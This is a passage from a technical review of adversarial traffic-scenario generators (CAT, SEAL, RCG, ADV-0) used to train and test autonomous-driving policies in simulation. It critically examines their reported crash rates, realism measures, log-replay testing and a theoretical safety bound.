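The saving depends heavily on the threshold. CAT's final crash rate was 15.95%, so it only just got below 16% near the end of training. CAT might never have reached a threshold of 15%, and a threshold of 17% could have made the saving much smaller. The saving in reaching 75% route completion was 32.1%, but solvable attacks with random sampling already achieved 30%, so by that measure the predictor made almost no difference to training speed.

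The count also leaves out the preparation. Testing 32 candidate paths in each of the 382 training scenes takes 12,224 drives of up to 80 steps each. That comes to nearly a million steps, more than twice the 386,000 saved. The predictor needed further drives with many saved policies, and the two expert policies also had to be trained. A step in the expert's drives takes less computation than a training step because no network has to learn from it. A developer can reuse all of this work for later policies, but for a single policy AlignADV probably takes more simulation than CAT.

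## SEAL and RCG: testing on dangers the generator did not make

If a policy crashes less often against the generator it trained with, it may drive more safely, or it may only have learned the patterns in that generator's attacks. For example, CAT's attack paths are fixed, so a policy can avoid a collision by arriving slightly late, but that wouldn't help against a driver who adjusts. Testing on held-out scenes can't show which explanation is right if the same generator produces the attacks in them.

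Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the problem with a robot that learns to walk east while an adversary pushes it with wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to push north, and it may become unstable when the wind stops. They trained simulated robots against one learned adversary each, then swapped adversaries between training runs. The robots did well against their own adversary and badly against the others, although every adversary had the same strength and training method. Robots that trained against three adversaries at once generally coped with the swap. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, use a stricter test, in which they train a new attacker against the finished policy and count the training steps the attacker needs to beat it.

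*Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* includes a similar swap for driving policies:

| Training traffic | Crash rate, CAT attacks | Crash rate, rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 45.4% | 46.1% |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% |
| Rule-based attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% |

The two kinds of attack were about equally hard for the policy trained on recordings. CAT training lowered the crash rate by 15.6 points against CAT's attacks but by only 7.2 against the rule-based ones, so about half of the improvement was lost when the generator changed. Rule-based training lowered it by 16.8 points against its own attacks and 10.6 against CAT's, a loss of over a third. These fractions are rough because the spreads are three to five points. SAGE's policy, which had trained on neither kind of attack, improved by 13 to 15 points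 against both.

However, the two rival generators are similar, since both alter the same kind of Waymo scene and use a single attacking car. Stoler and colleagues therefore added a test in SEAL on recorded scenes that no generator had altered.

### How SEAL chooses an attack

SEAL (skill-enabled adversary learning) starts from the same 32 candidate paths as CAT, but it ranks them differently. CAT checks whether a path would have hit the policy's recent drives. SEAL uses a network to predict how close the two vehicles will come and how much the ego vehicle will change its behaviour. The network learns to predict the sum of two measures:

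$$f_{\text{coll}} = e^{-d_{\min}/8}, \qquad f_{\text{diff}} = 1 - e^{-D/8}$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the drive, and $D$ is the difference between the ego vehicle's position in this drive and in the previous one, summed over time steps. SEAL averages the prediction over the policy's last five drives and picks the path with the highest average.

An attack can therefore score well by forcing a swerve or a hard brake without any contact, though it would score zero under CAT's collision measure. But the measures are crude. If distances are in metres and run between the cars' centres, two cars that scrape side by side are about 2 metres apart and score 0.78 for closeness. Passing with a metre to spare scores 0.69, which is higher than the 0.57 for a rear-end crash with the centres 4.5 metres apart. The second measure hardly distinguishes a small adjustment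 from an emergency swerve, because an average shift of 30 centimetres over 80 time steps gives $D = 24$ and a score of 0.95, already close to the maximum.

The network learned from simulations in which a rule-based driver controlled the ego vehicle. It receives the current policy's earlier drives as input, but it learned about reactions from the rule-based driver.

### An attacker that reacts

SEAL's attacking car follows the chosen path until shortly before the expected moment of greatest danger. A learned policy then takes over, using the rest of the path as a guide. The policy chooses a skill, a one-second manoeuvre such as cutting in or braking hard, carries it out, and then chooses another based on the ego vehicle's new position. In one example, CAT's attacker crashes into the ego vehicle, while SEAL's reacts in time and narrowly misses it.

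To build the skills, Stoler and colleagues cut simulated drives into short pieces and trained a network to compress and reproduce them. They labelled pieces from the last two seconds before a collision as adversarial and pieces from safe driving as benign. The attacker chooses skills that resemble the adversarial ones. The drives came from MetaDrive's rule-based driver, though the researchers call the skills human-like. The attacker resembles a human driver mainly in choosing whole manoeuvres instead of separate steering and throttle commands.

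How realistic the attacks are depends on the measure. Stoler and colleagues measured how much the attackers' turning, acceleration, collisions with other cars and departures from the road differed from those in the recordings. The average difference was 0.09 for SEAL, 0.14 for CAT and 0.33 for GOOSE, a generator that learns to reshape the attacker's recorded path. However, Kim and Choi (2026), in *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation*, found that SEAL's attackers left the road in 19% of cases and CAT's in 12%.

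### Finding danger in recordings

To find difficult real scenes, the researchers used a scoring method from *SafeShift* (Stoler, Navarro and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper by the same group. The method scores each road user's movements by measures such as time-to-collision and the braking needed to avoid a crash. It then repeats the calculation as if that road user had continued along its lane at constant speed, like a distracted driver, while the others moved as recorded, and uses the higher of the two scores. For example, if a driver brakes early for a merging truck, the recording is uneventful, but the second score is higher because carrying on would have been dangerous.

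SEAL's test used 100 scenes drawn at random from those whose interacting road users scored in the top fifth of the Waymo dataset. The policies had trained on 400 ordinary scenes. The other tests used 100 held-out ordinary scenes, once as recorded and once with attacks from each of the three generators.

### Results on generated and real danger

Each cell gives the percentage of scenarios in which the policy reached its goal, crashed, or left the road, in that order.

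| Test scenarios | Trained without attacks | Trained with GOOSE | Trained with CAT | Trained with SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOSE attacks | 41 / 37 / 23 | 37 / 35 / 30 | 35 / 27 / 39 | 44 / 27 / 27 |
| CAT attacks | 32 / 46 / 22 | 25 / 47 / 31 | 32 / 32 / 40 | 42 / 32 / 24 |
| SEAL attacks | 33 / 50 / 21 | 26 / 46 / 27 | 31 / 34 / 36 | 38 / 36 / 25 |
| Ordinary recordings | 48 / 21 / 28 | 44 / 23 / 34 | 50 / 15 / 36 | 59 / 15 / 27 |
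| Recordings selected for danger | 28 / 38 / 33 | 19 / 42 / 36 | 24 / 38 / 37 | 38 / 29 / 33 |

The researchers trained each policy four times and averaged the middle two results for each figure, so the three figures in a cell don't always add up to 100.

Training with CAT reduced the policy's crash rate under CAT's own attacks from 46% to 32%. It helped about as much against SEAL's attacks, so the policy hadn't learned to handle only CAT's attacks. But on the recordings selected for danger (the last row), it crashed in 38% of scenes, the same as the policy trained without attacks. Testing only on generated attacks would have missed this, even with several generators. Those tests are less independent than they look, because CAT and SEAL choose from the same predictor's paths and all three generators altered the same 100 scenes.

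SEAL's policy doesn't show this pattern. Compared with training without attacks, training with SEAL raised the policy's success rate by 5 points under SEAL's own attacks, 10 under CAT's, and 10 on the dangerous recordings. If the policy had mainly learned to handle features specific to SEAL's attacks, its gain should have been largest there.

SEAL's policy outperforms CAT's largely because it stays on the road more often. The two policies crashed equally often in three of the tests, and SEAL's crashed slightly more often under SEAL's attacks. It crashed clearly less often only on the dangerous recordings, in 29% of scenes against 38% for CAT's. MetaDrive also ends an episode when the car crosses a yellow centre line, so a policy that swerves across one to escape an attacker fails just as if it had crashed.

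### The gain of more than 20%

Stoler and colleagues report that SEAL raised the success rate by 21.5%, which is the average of its relative gains on five tests. For each test, they took the difference in success rate between SEAL's policy and the best of the other three, and divided it by the other policy's rate. On the dangerous recordings, for example, the rise from 28% to 38% counts as a 36% gain. The average difference across the five tests is 7.4 percentage points.

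The lead was smaller in the group's next paper, *RCG* (Stoler, Yang and colleagues, 2025). On the same five kinds of test, SEAL's policy led the best alternative by an average of only 2.8 points, or about 8%. Under GOOSE's attacks, it did slightly worse than the policy trained without attacks. *RCG* averages all four training runs instead of the middle two, but that can't explain the whole change, because the success rate of SEAL's policy under CAT's attacks fell from 42% to 34%, and the later runs varied by only about three points. The lead held up best on the dangerous recordings, at 7 points, although the results there varied by about 10 points between runs.

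Kim and Choi, at a different university, repeated the comparison with 1,000 training scenarios per method and also found that SEAL helped on real danger and CAT didn't. On recordings selected using SafeShift's scores, the policy trained with SEAL succeeded in 35% of scenes, compared with 30% for training on unaltered recordings and 29% for CAT. Its crash rate was 27%, compared with 32% for unaltered recordings and 33% for CAT.

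In the same experiment, training with Adv-BMT raised the crash rate on the dangerous recordings to 38%. In tests by its own developers, Adv-BMT had cut crashes both in ordinary traffic and under attack. Kim and Choi's training may explain part of the difference, because they seem to have used a fixed set of scenarios for each method. They were also comparing these methods with their own generator, COSTER, which works backwards from a collision, as Adv-BMT does, but uses a traffic prior to choose when and where the collision happens. The policy trained with COSTER did best, with 41% success and 22% crashes. Developers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so comparisons among the rivals are more neutral evidence.

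### RCG: learning from real crashes

RCG (real-world crash grounding) replaces the ranking step in CAT or SEAL with a comparison to unsafe driving in real crashes. The researchers chose roughly 144 crashes from about 1,000 surveillance videos of accidents, leaving out poor footage and unavoidable collisions. They used image-recognition software to estimate how each vehicle had moved, then labelled the manoeuvres of 385 road users as safe, neutral or unsafe. Of the 117 unsafe manoeuvres, 83 were failures to react at all, whereas a generator that searches for collisions makes the other car head for the ego vehicle.

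These examples are too few to train a generator from scratch, so RCG first learns from the Waymo recordings. It labels movements unsafe if they were riskier than continuing at constant speed, and safe if they were less risky. A network turns each movement and the surrounding traffic into a list of 16 numbers. Training moves lists with the same label closer together and lists with different labels further apart. The researchers then adjust only a small part of the network on the crash videos, because it memorised the few examples when they adjusted all of it.

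To choose an attack, RCG keeps the six of the 32 candidate paths that come closest to the policy's recent drives. From these, it picks the one whose numerical encoding is nearest to those of known unsafe movements. The known examples appear to come from the Waymo recordings, so the crash videos influence the choice only by changing which movements the network encodes as similar.

The crash videos seem to help. On average across the paper's seven tests, SEAL's policy succeeded in 39.8% of scenarios. With RCG's ranking but no crash videos, the figure was 38.4%, and with the videos it was 42.8%. The paper doesn't split this comparison into generated and real scenarios.

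### Generated gains and real gains

The next table gives the success rates in each test. The last two rows are tests on attacks that RCG itself selected.

| Test scenarios | No attacks | CAT | CAT with RCG | SEAL | SEAL with RCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recordings | 49.8% | 50.5% | 52.2% | 54.5% | 55.5% |
| Recordings selected for danger | 29.0% | 29.5% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 36.5% |
| GOOSE attacks | 41.0% | 36.8% | 41.2% | 39.2% | 46.0% |
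| CAT attacks | 31.5% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 34.0% | 38.0% |
| SEAL attacks | 31.2% | 32.0% | 35.8% | 35.8% | 38.2% |
| CAT attacks chosen by RCG | 35.8% | 39.2% | 41.8% | 37.5% | 43.8% |
| SEAL attacks chosen by RCG | 34.8% | 36.2% | 40.0% | 41.0% | 41.8% |

The paper's average improvement of 9.2% is again relative. In percentage points, adding RCG to CAT or SEAL raised success by about 4.0 on generated attacks but only 1.6 on recordings. On the dangerous recordings, it added 3.7 points to CAT and none to SEAL. CAT's results on those recordings varied by more than 10 points between training runs, so the 3.7-point gain could easily be chance.

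RCG's policies gained 4.4 points on average against attacks from the original GOOSE, CAT and SEAL, and 3.4 against attacks that RCG had selected. The improvement therefore carries over from one generator to another, but there is little evidence that it carries over to real danger. By contrast, SEAL's gains over training without attacks in the same table were about 6 points on recordings and less than 3 on generated attacks.

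RCG also had almost no effect on crashes. Averaged over all the tests, the crash rate went from 28.5% to 28.6% with CAT and from 31.3% to 30.7% with SEAL. Policies did stay on the road more often, with off-road failures falling by 3.7 points with CAT and 2.4 with SEAL. This may be because RCG's attacks are milder and leave a policy more chance to practise ordinary steering. The tested policies succeeded in about 39% of scenarios with RCG's attacks, compared with 32% with CAT's and 33% with SEAL's. Training on equally mild attacks chosen without RCG would show whether resemblance to real crashes adds anything.

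### What recorded danger can't test

Testing on the dangerous recordings also has a weakness, because it uses log replay. If the policy slows from 15 to 10 metres per second where the human driver didn't, a replayed car following 22.5 metres behind at 15 metres per second hits it 4.5 seconds later. An overcautious policy can therefore look dangerous. Log replay can also make a policy look safer than it is, because a car that braked for the ego vehicle in the recording will brake again even if the policy has given it no reason to.

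Results from nuPlan, a planning benchmark based on recorded drives, show that a planner's score can depend heavily on whether the other cars react to it. *CaRL* (2025) reports that a car following the recorded human path scores 93.5 when the other cars replay their recorded movements, but 80.3 when they react by simple rules. The learned planner Diffusion Planner drops from 90 to 83, while CaRL's own policy hardly changes (91.3 and 90.6). CaRL's policy therefore scores clearly higher than the other two only when traffic is reactive.

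Reactive traffic isn't necessarily a fairer test, because simple rules don't reproduce human reactions. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based cars with learned ones that behave more realistically. Learned planners do comparatively better in this traffic, according to *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). That paper also cites a 2025 study by Hagedorn and colleagues in which planners looked better in rule-based traffic than among learned drivers, and ranked differently. Nobody appears to have repeated SEAL's test on dangerous recordings with reactive traffic, which could shrink or widen the difference between SEAL and CAT.

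The selected scenes also mostly ended safely. When the ego vehicle repeats the human driver's path, it succeeds in 97 of the 100 dangerous scenes, and the researchers attribute such failures to limitations of the simulation. The test therefore measures whether a policy can handle situations that a human driver got through, often by braking early, and it includes almost no situations in which human drivers crash.

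SEAL's policy succeeded in only 38% of these scenes and failed in about 40% of ordinary ones. A policy that fails this often can improve its score considerably by learning to stay in its lane, without getting better at emergencies. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* also examines whether the improvements from ADV-0 persist against varied attacks and in rare events from real traffic.

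RCG's reconstructed crashes could provide the missing test, since each is a real situation that a human driver failed to handle and that the researchers judged avoidable. So far, the researchers have used these crashes only to shape attacks. The positions are estimated from video and reliable maps are often missing, so researchers can't yet check in simulation whether a policy stayed on the road.

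## ADV-0: an attacker that changes with the policy

CAT and SEAL choose attacks by a fixed rule, so a policy could learn to exploit whatever the rule overlooks. *ADV-0* (Nie, Tang and colleagues, 2026, also titled *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*) keeps retraining the attack generator as the policy improves. It also searches for attacks that lower the policy's total reward, including its reward for progress, whereas CAT searches only for collisions.

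### The attack distribution

The policy earns one point per metre of progress, a small bonus for speed, and 10 points for arriving. It loses 10 points for a crash or for leaving the road. Let $J(\pi, Y)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ when the attacking vehicle follows path $Y$. The ideal attacker chooses the distribution $G$ over paths that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y \sim G}\left[J(\pi, Y)\right] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, P_{\text{prior}})$$

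The divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $G$ departs from the traffic prior, and is zero when the two are identical. The temperature $\tau$ sets the price of departing from it. The solution is

$$P^*(Y \mid X) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{prior}}(Y \mid X)\, e^{-J(\pi, Y)/\tau}$$

where $X$ is the map and the starting traffic, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two paths are equally common in ordinary traffic and one costs the policy $\tau$ points more, the attacker chooses it about 2.7 times as often. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the attacker always picks the worst path. At very high temperatures it drives like ordinary traffic.

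In practice, DenseTNT proposes 32 candidate paths, as in CAT, and ADV-0 draws one at random with probability

$$P(Y_k) = \frac{e^{-\hat J(Y_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{32} e^{-\hat J(Y_j)/\tau}}$$

where $\hat J$ is an estimate of the return. The prior has dropped out of this formula. That would be correct if the candidates were random draws from ordinary traffic, because common paths would then appear more often. But if they are separate destinations, as in CAT, an unlikely path competes on equal terms with a common one.

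Suppose three candidates would leave the policy with scaled returns of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5:

| Return under the attack | Chance at τ = 0.01 | Chance at τ = 0.1 | Chance at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | over 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | under 0.001 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | practically 0 | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Nie and colleagues train with a temperature of 0.1 but don't say how they scale the returns. The scale strongly affects how often the attacker picks the worst path. Typical returns in their tests are around 45. With unscaled returns of 20, 30 and 50, the attacker would pick the worst path almost every time at a temperature of 0.1, and 88% of the time even at a temperature of 5.

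### Estimating the return from old drives

Simulating all 32 candidates before every episode would take too long, so ADV-0 stores the policy's last five drives in each scene, as CAT does. It lays each candidate path over each stored drive and adds up the points until the drive ends or the two cars overlap. The estimate is the average over the stored drives:

$$\hat J(Y_k) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} R_{\text{proxy}}(Y^{\text{ego}}_i, Y_k)$$

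For example, a stored drive that covers 40 metres and reaches its destination scores 50 points. A candidate that hits the car after 15 metres reduces the score to 15 − 10 = 5, and one that hits it after 35 metres reduces the score to 25. A candidate that never touches the car leaves the score at 50.

This shortcut weakens the claim that ADV-0 targets the whole reward. The stored drives don't react to the new attack, so an attack can change the estimate only by colliding with one of them. An attack path that would make the policy stop at a junction for eight seconds gets the same estimate as a harmless path, unless it also collides with a stored drive. The progress term only makes early collisions count for more than late ones, and CAT's discount has a similar effect.

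The chosen attacks nevertheless do more than cause crashes. Nie and colleagues took policies from four stages of training and simulated every candidate in 20 held-out scenes. They repeated this for five training runs, which made 12,800 drives. They could then compare ADV-0's choice with the attack that really hurt the policy most:

| How the attack was chosen | Average return | Crash rate | Other failures |
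|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 43.2 | 31% | 7% |
| By collisions only | 34.6 | 57% | 8% |
| By ADV-0's estimate | 29.9 | 51% | 21% |
| By simulating all 32 | 27.6 | 54% | 23% |

ADV-0's estimate led to fewer crashes than the collision-only rule but far more failures of other kinds. This may be because attacks that would have caused early collisions in the old drives force the current policy into hasty evasive moves, which can take the car off the road or leave it stuck.

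The estimate ranked the most damaging candidate first 61% of the time and in the top four 84% of the time. This seems accurate enough, since policies trained with the estimate crashed in 24.0% of tests, compared with 23.7% for policies trained with full simulation of the candidates.

### Retraining the generator

Choosing well from 32 candidates helps only if at least one is a path the policy can't yet handle. ADV-0 therefore retrains the predictor with direct preference optimization, which AlignADV uses to favour survivable attacks. ADV-0 instead favours the path with the lower estimated return. It trains on a pair only if the estimates differ by more than 5 points and the paths are more than 2 metres apart, so that small errors in the estimate don't decide the preference.

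The policy and the generator take turns training. The policy trains for five updates against the current generator. The generator then trains on batches of 32 scenes with the policy held fixed, using pairs based on the policy's recent drives. Throughout, a frozen copy of the original predictor is the reference for ordinary traffic, which discourages the generator from drifting too far from it.

Candidates that miss every stored drive in a scene all have the same estimate, so every pair includes at least one path that hits a stored drive. Retraining therefore pushes the generator toward paths that collide sooner and with more of the recent drives. Like CAT, ADV-0 doesn't check whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the collision.

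Retraining the predictor raises the crash rate less than the selection rule does. Attacks on a policy trained on recordings caused a crash in 12.5% of scenes when the original predictor's own probabilities determined the path. Choosing the candidate with the lowest estimated return raised this to 36.3%, and retraining raised it further to 40.7%. Retraining changed the kind of attack more than the crash rate. The share of attacks from the rarest groups of movements rose from 14% to 25%, and the share with a critically short time-to-collision rose from 54% to 69%.

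Nie and colleagues tested whether the generator needs to keep changing by retraining another one only once, against the initial policy, with the same amount of generator training. Policies trained against this generator crashed in 37.8% of tests, compared with 25.5% when retraining continued. Policies trained on unaltered recordings crashed in 34.4%, so training against a generator fitted only to the initial policy was worse than training without one.

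This is good evidence against fitting an attacker to a policy that has barely learned to drive. Such a policy has different weaknesses from a competent one, so the result is weaker evidence for continually retraining the attacker. Retraining the attacker once, against a half-trained policy, would be a fairer comparison. The experiment also used only the TD3 learning algorithm, with which retraining helped most.

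### Why the worst attack is not the best teacher

Nie and colleagues compared several temperatures and found that always choosing the worst candidate trained worse policies than a temperature of 0.1. They suggest that an overly aggressive attacker overwhelms the policy early in training. A temperature of 5 also trained worse policies than 0.1, because the attacks were nearly random and no longer focused on the policy's weaknesses.

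Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) softened the attacker in a similar way in an earlier paper, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*. They trained simulated robots against an adversary that began by acting at random, then lowered its temperature as the robot learned, until it always chose its strongest move. Their method outperformed ordinary adversarial training on several walking and navigation tasks. If worst-case attacks are a problem only because they come too early, ADV-0 should also benefit from a falling temperature. If they do harm even late in training, a fixed moderate temperature is better. ADV-0's published comparison covers only fixed temperatures, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

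More varied attacks could also explain the result. An attacker that always takes the top candidate repeats nearly the same attack each time a scene comes up, until the stored drives change. At 0.1, the policy also trains against lower-ranked candidates. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that a single adversary can't produce this variety by adding random noise to its pushes, because the noise averages out. ADV-0 avoids this problem by sampling whole paths, so it can cut in during one episode and brake hard in the next.

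Temperature also affects how cautious the policy becomes. In the earlier merge example, waiting became the better choice once attacks exceeded 7.3% of episodes. An attack leaves a merging car 110 points worse off, so the ideal attacker multiplies the odds of an attack by $e^{110/\tau}$. If attacks make up 0.1% of ordinary traffic, a temperature of 50 raises their share to 0.9%, and the policy should still merge. A temperature of 10 raises it to 98%, and the policy should wait.

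### Results in five kinds of traffic

For the main experiment, Nie and colleagues trained policies on 400 Waymo scenes in MetaDrive and tested them on 100 others. They used six reinforcement learning algorithms, with five training runs each. They ran the test scenes both as recorded and with attacks from four generators, including SAGE from *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*. The table gives crash rates averaged over the six algorithms.

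| Training traffic | Ordinary | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% | 32.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% | 28.7% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% | 27.9% |
| ADV-0, no retraining | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% | 25.8% |
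| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% | 24.0% |

ADV-0's policies crashed a quarter less often than those trained on recordings and 14% less often than CAT's. Their average crash rate was lower than CAT's with all six algorithms, by between 2.6 and 5.5 percentage points, so the lead can't be due to a lucky training run. However, every column uses the same 100 scenes, so a lead of four points is about four scenes.

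ADV-0 keeps about half of its lead over CAT without retraining, when the only changes are the return estimate and the random choice among candidates. The benefit of retraining also depends heavily on the learning algorithm. Retraining lowered the average crash rate from 31.4% to 25.5% with TD3, but by only about one point on average with the other five algorithms. The improvement was less than a point for PPO and GRPO, so anyone using them could reasonably leave retraining out.

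Retraining also takes time. A million training steps took 5.9 hours with the full ADV-0 system, 4.5 without retraining, and 4.0 with CAT. In the same time as ADV-0, CAT could train for almost 50% more steps. Nie and colleagues compared the methods after equal numbers of steps, so the table doesn't show which would do better with equal computing time.

The experiment shows no sign of overcaution. In ordinary traffic, ADV-0's policies completed 74.2% of their route, compared with 69.2% for policies trained on recordings. They had about 5 fewer crashes per 100 episodes, and the paper's count of safety violations implies about 6 fewer departures from the road. If each failure cuts off half the route, 11 fewer failures per 100 episodes would raise route completion by about 5.5 points, close to the actual 5. A large slowdown would probably have cancelled part of that gain, but average speeds would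 be a better test of overcaution.

TD3 is an exception to ADV-0's good results in ordinary traffic. When trained with TD3, ADV-0's policies crashed in 18.7% of unaltered scenes and CAT's in 16.0%. The difference is within the spread between runs, but Zhang and colleagues used TD3 to develop CAT.

### Did the other policies overfit to their attacks?

The table doesn't support Nie and colleagues' claim that the rival methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. Policies trained on rule-based attacks crashed in 27.9% of tests with those attacks, while CAT's policies, which had never trained on them, crashed in 26.1%. Under CAT's attacks, the two groups crashed at nearly the same rate, 31.1% and 31.3%.

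Comparing each group with the policies trained on recordings also suggests that the rival policies were somewhat less safe than ADV-0's everywhere, rather than overfitted to their own attacks. CAT training reduced crashes by 5.5 points under CAT's attacks and by 4.9 under rule-based ones. Rule-based training reduced them by 3.1 points under its own attacks and by 5.7 under CAT's. An overfitted policy would have improved most under the attacks it trained on, as the robots did in the swap test by Vinitsky and colleagues.

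ADV-0's policies improved by 7.6 to 9.7 points under all four kinds of attack, which is good evidence that they learned something general about surviving attacks. But this doesn't show that ADV-0 fixed overfitting in the other methods, because those methods showed no overfitting in these tests.

The earlier swap in the SAGE paper did find one, but the rule-based attacks may have been milder in the new cross-tests. In a separate test of attack strength, these attacks made a PPO policy trained on recordings crash in 70% of scenes, but such policies crashed in only 38% in the cross-tests. For the other three generators, the crash rates in the two tests are within about two percentage points of each other.

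Route completion in ordinary traffic was 68.2% after training on rule-based attacks, one point lower than after training on recordings. In CAT's original experiment, the loss was ten points. If the training also used a milder version of the attacks, that could explain the smaller loss here.

The five kinds of traffic are also less varied than they seem, because ADV-0 and CAT choose from paths generated by the same predictor. Nie and colleagues tested SEAL as an attacker but did not train policies with it, so there is no direct comparison between training with ADV-0 and training with SEAL, which had done better than CAT on recorded dangerous scenarios.

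Their other evidence on overfitting is that the gap between results on training and test scenes narrowed when they retrained the generator. This is encouraging, but the gap can also narrow because training has become harder, even if the policy does no better on test scenes, so the lower crash rates on held-out scenes are better evidence. Guo and colleagues make overfitting easier to judge by reporting improvements separately for scenes used in tuning and other scenes, at both the original attack strength and a higher one.

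### Tests on recorded danger

Nie and colleagues searched another 500 Waymo recordings for rare and dangerous situations. They selected scenes with a time-to-collision below 0.4 seconds, scenes in which one road user crossed another's path within a second, scenes with very abrupt braking or changes in acceleration, and scenes with unusual movements. The four groups seem to contain 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes, respectively. They ran each scene once with log replay and once with reactive traffic.

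A near miss here is an episode without a collision in which time-to-collision falls below one second or the gap falls below half a metre. The table also gives the share of driving time when avoiding a collision would have required braking harder than 6 metres per second squared. All figures are averages over the four groups.

| Training traffic | Near misses, reactive | Near misses, log replay | Time needing hard braking, reactive | Time needing hard braking, log replay |
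|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 89.5% | 85.1% | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Rule-based attacks | 74.5% | 68.8% | 48.8% | 52.1% |
| CAT | 83.0% | 75.4% | 44.8% | 51.2% |
| ADV-0 | 63.5% | 61.0% | 33.7% | 36.5% |

ADV-0's policies did best on both measures. The methods rank the same on near misses in both kinds of traffic, so log replay alone can't explain that ranking. ADV-0's policies also drove more smoothly, with about 12 to 18% less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) than CAT's.

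But the paper gives no crash rates for these scenes. Crashes don't count as near misses, so a policy could improve its near-miss figure by crashing more. The fall in time needing hard braking makes that unlikely, though the paper's appendix defines this measure differently, by violations of a safe distance. Driving slowly would also improve nearly everything in the table. Without speeds or route completion for these scenes, we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from anticipating danger and how much from driving slowly.

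Nie and colleagues' claim that ADV-0 achieved the highest safety margins in these tests is slightly too strong. With log replay, the policies trained on rule-based attacks had a longer average minimum time-to-collision, 1.60 seconds compared with 1.53 for ADV-0. The spread was about half a second for the rule-based policies, so the two are effectively tied.

### Fine-tuning planners

Nie and colleagues also used ADV-0 to fine-tune two planners that had learned by imitation. PlanTF scores several possible paths, while SMART builds a path piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. Averaged over the five kinds of traffic, PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. Route completion rose by more than four points for both.

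The planners improved mainly under attack. In ordinary traffic, PlanTF's crash rate fell by only 2.1 points and SMART's by 2.5. The experiment also lacks a control like AdvSim's, which here would be a planner fine-tuned in the same way on ordinary scenes. Reinforcement learning alone could considerably improve a planner previously trained only by imitation.

Nie and colleagues report that the safer planners gave up some efficiency. The penalty for deviating from 10 metres per second grew by 19% for PlanTF and 8% for SMART, which they attribute to more conservative speeds. But the planned progress over two seconds also grew, by 16% and 14%. If that progress is in metres, PlanTF's planned speed rose from about 7 to about 8 metres per second. Planning to travel further isn't obviously more conservative. The penalty could have grown because speeds varied more around the target, so the increase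 is weak evidence of a trade-off between safety and efficiency.

### The guarantee

Nie and colleagues prove that a policy's return in real traffic can't fall too far below its return under attack:

$$J(\pi, P_{\text{real}}) \ge J(\pi, P_{\text{adv}}) - \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}(G \,\|\, G_{\text{ref}})\right]}$$

$P_{\text{real}}$ and $P_{\text{adv}}$ stand for real and attacked traffic, $G$ is the retrained generator and $G_{\text{ref}}$ the original predictor. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99 in the experiments, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest value a situation can have. Take 50 for $V_{\max}$, a little above the typical return, and a divergence of only 0.01. The penalty is then

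$$\frac{1.414 \times 0.99 \times 50}{0.01} \times \sqrt{0.01} \approx 700$$

A policy that scores 45 under attack is therefore guaranteed to score at least −655 in real traffic. A car that crashes immediately scores about −10, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful.

The paper's own values make the bound looser still. It defines $V_{\max}$ as the largest reward for one step divided by $1-\gamma$. Arriving earns 10 points in one step, so $V_{\max}$ is at least 1,000 and the penalty at least 14,000. The paper also lists a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million steps without defining it. If this is the divergence in the formula, the penalty is about 3,600 even with $V_{\max}$ at 50. With the same $V_{\max}$, the penalty would fall below 45 only if the divergence were under about 0.00004, which would leave the generator almost indistinguishable from ordinary traffic.

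The bound is so loose partly because the proof counts the whole difference between the two generators at every step and adds these up, although the attacker picks only one path per episode. The matching bound on safety violations has the same problem. With a divergence of 0.01 and each violation counted as 1, it allows 1,400 more violations per drive in real traffic than under attack, while the highest average in any of the paper's tests is 1.35.

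The main problem is what the bound compares, and a tighter calculation wouldn't solve it. The proof assumes that the original predictor reproduces real traffic. If so, a developer could train on the predictor's ordinary traffic, where the divergence is zero and the penalty disappears. For any policy, the right-hand side is highest when there is no attack. The bound limits how much adversarial training can mislead a developer about ordinary driving, but it gives no reason to expect that attacks will improve that driving. If rare real events differ from the predictor's traffic, as the method's purpose suggests, the bound needs a further penalty for that difference.

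Nie and colleagues also prove that an idealised version of the training converges to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Each round of exact updates shrinks the remaining error by at least 1%. They acknowledge that the real system only approximates this idealised version, using a limited list of paths and estimated returns. The proof assumes the attacker can respond to each action of the ego vehicle, whereas ADV-0's attacker commits to a path before the episode starts.

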